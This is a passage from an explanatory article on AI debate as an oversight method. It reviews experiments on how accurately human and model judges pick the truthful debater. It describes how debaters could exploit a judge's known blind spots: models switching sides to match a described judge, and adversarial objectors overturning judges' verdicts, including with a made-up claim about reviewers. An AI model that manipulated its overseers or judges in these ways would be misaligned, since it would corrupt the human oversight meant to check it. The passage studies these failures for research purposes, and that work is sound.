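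Ninety-two people are too few to establish that the error rate γ is below one half, because the 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 47 to 67 percent. Carro and colleagues' significance test (p = 0.028) compares accuracy before and after the debate, and judges who start at 41 percent can improve and still do no better than chance. In their group experiments, another 232 people read a debate and gave a verdict alone before discussing it. Of all 324 people, 190 were right, or 58.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 64 percent. That puts γ below one half, though not by much.

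People did better in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. In 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing sources the researchers supplied, and the judge could question the debaters between rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, with sceptics ending at 69.0 percent and the others at 71.1. An error rate of 0.30 would allow any stake from 43 to 234 euros for the lamp. These judges were better informed from the start, so it is hard to tell how much the sources and the questioning contributed.

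### Why a passing average is not enough

The parties to a dispute know which dispute they are in. Suppose half of all parcels travel with a courier whose records the judge reads well, and he is right about them 85 percent of the time. The other half travel with a courier whose tracking codes he tends to read backwards, and he is right about those only 30 percent of the time. His average is 57.5 percent, almost the same as for Carro and colleagues' readers. With a price and a stake of 100 euros, a seller who contests a complaint gains or loses these amounts on average:

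| | First courier (γ = 0.15) | Second courier (γ = 0.7) | Both together (γ = 0.425) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sent the lamp | +70 | −40 | +15 |
| He kept the lamp | −70 | +40 | −15 |

If nobody knew which courier's codes the judge misreads, the parties would rely on the last column and behave honestly. Once they know, every sale through the second courier goes wrong. A seller who sent the lamp would give in to a false complaint, and one who kept it would contest a true complaint. The seller therefore keeps the lamp, and the buyer stays silent because complaining would lose her 200 euros with probability 0.7, or 140 on average, which is more than the 100 she paid.

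If this judge were right 57.5 percent of the time on every question, two debaters choosing between the truth and a lie would both do best to tell the truth every time. Because his accuracy is uneven, both do best to tell the truth on half the questions and lie on the other half, provided they can tell the two kinds of question apart. Debates could therefore produce true answers every time under one judge and only half the time under another with the same average accuracy.

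Measured accuracy is about as uneven as in this example. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges, those who began at least 70 percent confident in the right answer still held it after 87 percent of debates, while those who began equally confident in the wrong answer switched to the right one after only 33 percent. Together, these confident judges were right 70.7 percent of the time. In Carro and colleagues' main condition, readers with a correct general belief about the technology reached 70.2 percent accuracy and those with a mistaken one reached 44.4 percent. For the second group, γ is 0.56 and no stake works, although with only 45 people this estimate is imprecise.

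These splits depend on what the judge believes, so a debater can exploit them only by knowing the judge's beliefs or guessing at a common misconception. Language models will adapt to a judge's beliefs without debate training. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), using moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They first established which side each of four models favoured, then described a judge who was likely to take the other side and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

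Accuracy also varies with whether the AI system is right, and this variation matters most for oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People could question an OpenAI model, which they knew was right most of the time. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. With its help, people were right 71 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent they would have reached by always accepting its answer.

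Participants were right on about 82 percent of the questions the model had answered correctly and about 38 percent of those it had got wrong. The 38 percent overstates their skill as judges, because in 20 of those 72 cases the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This made no clear difference overall (73 percent against 69), but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

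Looking things up may not help either. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), focuses on a different experiment, in which people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple forms of assistance and that little can be concluded from the results about oversight methods in general.

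### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The table compares their accuracy with that of the 92 human readers:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 0.15 |
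| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.21 |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 0.53 |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's loss came close (p = 0.068). The condition on γ depends on how accurate a judge is after the debate, not on whether the debate improved its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate but still erred half as often as people did.

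But the larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, and a judge that can already answer a question doesn't need a debate. To imitate a judge who starts out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about each technology. With a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93.4 percent of the time after the debate. With a false one, it was right 8.1 percent of the time, down from 13.1 percent before. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy improved more after the debates, but with a false belief it still rose only from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The instructions told the judges both to stay in character and to revise their beliefs if the debate gave them good reason, so these figures may partly measure how well a model plays a role.

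In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, role-play made the model judge more accurate. GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 claims correctly 69.8 percent of the time without a persona and 78.5 percent of the time when it imitated the human participants, including the sceptics.

The judges in these experiments had to decide which debater to believe. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual puzzles, where a judge can also try to check the answer for itself. They showed each judge a proposer's answer, first alone and then with a critic's opening statement. The changes in the two acceptance rates, in percentage points, were:

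| Debaters | Judge | Change in a | Change in b | Change in a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

The first two judges had been accepting too many wrong answers, and the critic gave them grounds to reject some. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right answers. The critic mostly corrected that, but it also led Opus 4.5 to accept a few more wrong ones. All three changes raise a − b, so a proposer gains more from being honest.

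The last two judges, whose critics were no better than they were, checked less when there was a critic. With only a proposer, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 16 to 31 percent with a critic. The three judges that benefited kept checking, and their final verdicts were about as accurate as the critic's own opinion. Rebuttals made no measurable difference to these results.

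Because they have only five pairs of models, Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis, but one further test supports it. On the programming problems, debate had beaten an unopposed proposer by 14 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. When they replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with one as large as the debaters, the advantage shrank to 3.3 points, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic and about the same with one.

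### Speaking order and sincerity

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment wrote their speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's latest one, because speaking order had swayed the judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment. In that earlier experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates between every pair of the four models. When the debaters took turns, Haiku favoured the second speaker in all but one of the six pairings, whereas Liu and colleagues' human judges had favoured the first. A developer therefore can't correct for speaking order by assuming that the bias always favours the same speaker. Simultaneous speeches avoid the problem, and the developer can show them to the judge in both orders.

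In the 2025 experiment, all four models won more often when they defended the side they favoured than when they argued against their own view. This only partly supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a model that sincerely believed something false would have the same advantage. The experiment gives no error rate because its questions had no agreed answers.

Insincere arguments could also look better than sincere ones. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model without being told which one matched that model's own view, and it tended to rate the opposing argument as clearer and more relevant. Perhaps a debater has to work harder to defend a position it doesn't hold. Judges who reward polish over substance could then favour the less sincere side.

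### Judges who change their minds under pressure

A judge who reaches the right verdict may not stick to it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a reply is harmful or whether an AI wrote a text. Each judge gave a verdict and then faced up to ten rounds of objections. Scripted objections overturned 25 to 71 percent of verdicts. A second model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies overturned 62 to 91 percent. Asking again without any objection, or reordering the same arguments, changed only 2 to 9 percent.

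One of the most effective scripted objections was a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge. How consistent a judge was when simply asked again poorly predicted whether it would keep its verdict when someone objected. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine when asked again, but it gave up 44 percent of its verdicts under sustained objections.

Between 56 and 63 percent of the verdict changes that followed scripted objections moved away from the correct answer, as did 70 percent of those that followed adaptive ones. The objector always opposed the judge's first verdict, so if that verdict was usually right, the objector was usually wrong. These figures are therefore not evidence that false arguments are more persuasive than true ones. A judge who is right in 70 cases out of 100 and then abandons 40 percent of his verdicts at random loses 28 right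 answers and gains 12, so 70 percent of his changes are for the worse. His accuracy falls from 70 to 54 percent, and γ rises from 0.30 to 0.46.

The researchers chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the tasks, scripted objections overturned 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, but the adaptive objector did as well as before. Nobody defended the judges' first verdicts, so the experiment is closer to a one-sided appeal, or to a debate in which the critic has the last word, than to an ordinary debate.

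### Whether more judges help

If fifteen judges each err 40 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them errs about 21 percent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{15-k}\approx0.213$$

Shared mistakes remove this gain, and a shared weakness can make a jury less accurate than one of its members. If fifteen judges each read the first courier's records correctly 85 percent of the time and the second's 30 percent of the time, the majority is almost always right about the first courier but right only 5 percent of the time about the second. The jury's average accuracy is 52.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for a single judge.

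The theoretical case for juries in debate depends on jurors having different blind spots. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right in 62.5 percent of the groups. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3 percent. Before the debate, the corresponding figures were 43.1 and 45.8 percent.

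Most of that rise of nearly 20 points came from the debate itself. The simple vote was right 62.5 percent of the time, about what would be expected from three independent judges who are each right 58.6 percent of the time. With only 72 groups, the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Groups were still right far more often when most members had started with a correct general belief (83.3 percent) than when most had started with a mistaken one (41.7 percent). Weighting votes by confidence raised the second figure only to 44.4 percent.

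Group discussion didn't improve accuracy. When groups discussed the debate and then voted again, accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

Voting did not make language models significantly more accurate. After a debate, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8 percent of the time, and panels of seven 56.3 percent. Carro and colleagues had instructed the copies to hold true or false beliefs, with a false majority on half of the panels, so a simple vote was likely to be right about half the time. When the copies had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion.

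The one exception was a discussion among seven judges drawn from five different models, which raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. On panels of identical copies, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the majority's side more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong. On the mixed panels, 11 percent of the outnumbered judges who were right switched, compared with 28 percent of those who were wrong. The judges on the mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds, so the gain may not come from mixing models. Nobody has tested whether a mixed panel would do as well by voting without discussion.

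A panel can also help identify doubtful cases. In *Jagged Judges*, the less the nine models agreed at first, the more likely each was to abandon its verdict under pressure. Their initial level of agreement predicted these changes better than asking one model the same question repeatedly. A developer could withhold rewards when the judges are split.

Verdicts can also be filtered by confidence. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the verdicts that debate readers gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61 to 75 percent, but discarded almost three quarters of the verdicts. The same filter would be riskier without an opposing debater, because people who questioned a single AI adviser grew more confident than the debate readers did, from 57 to 73, without becoming more accurate.
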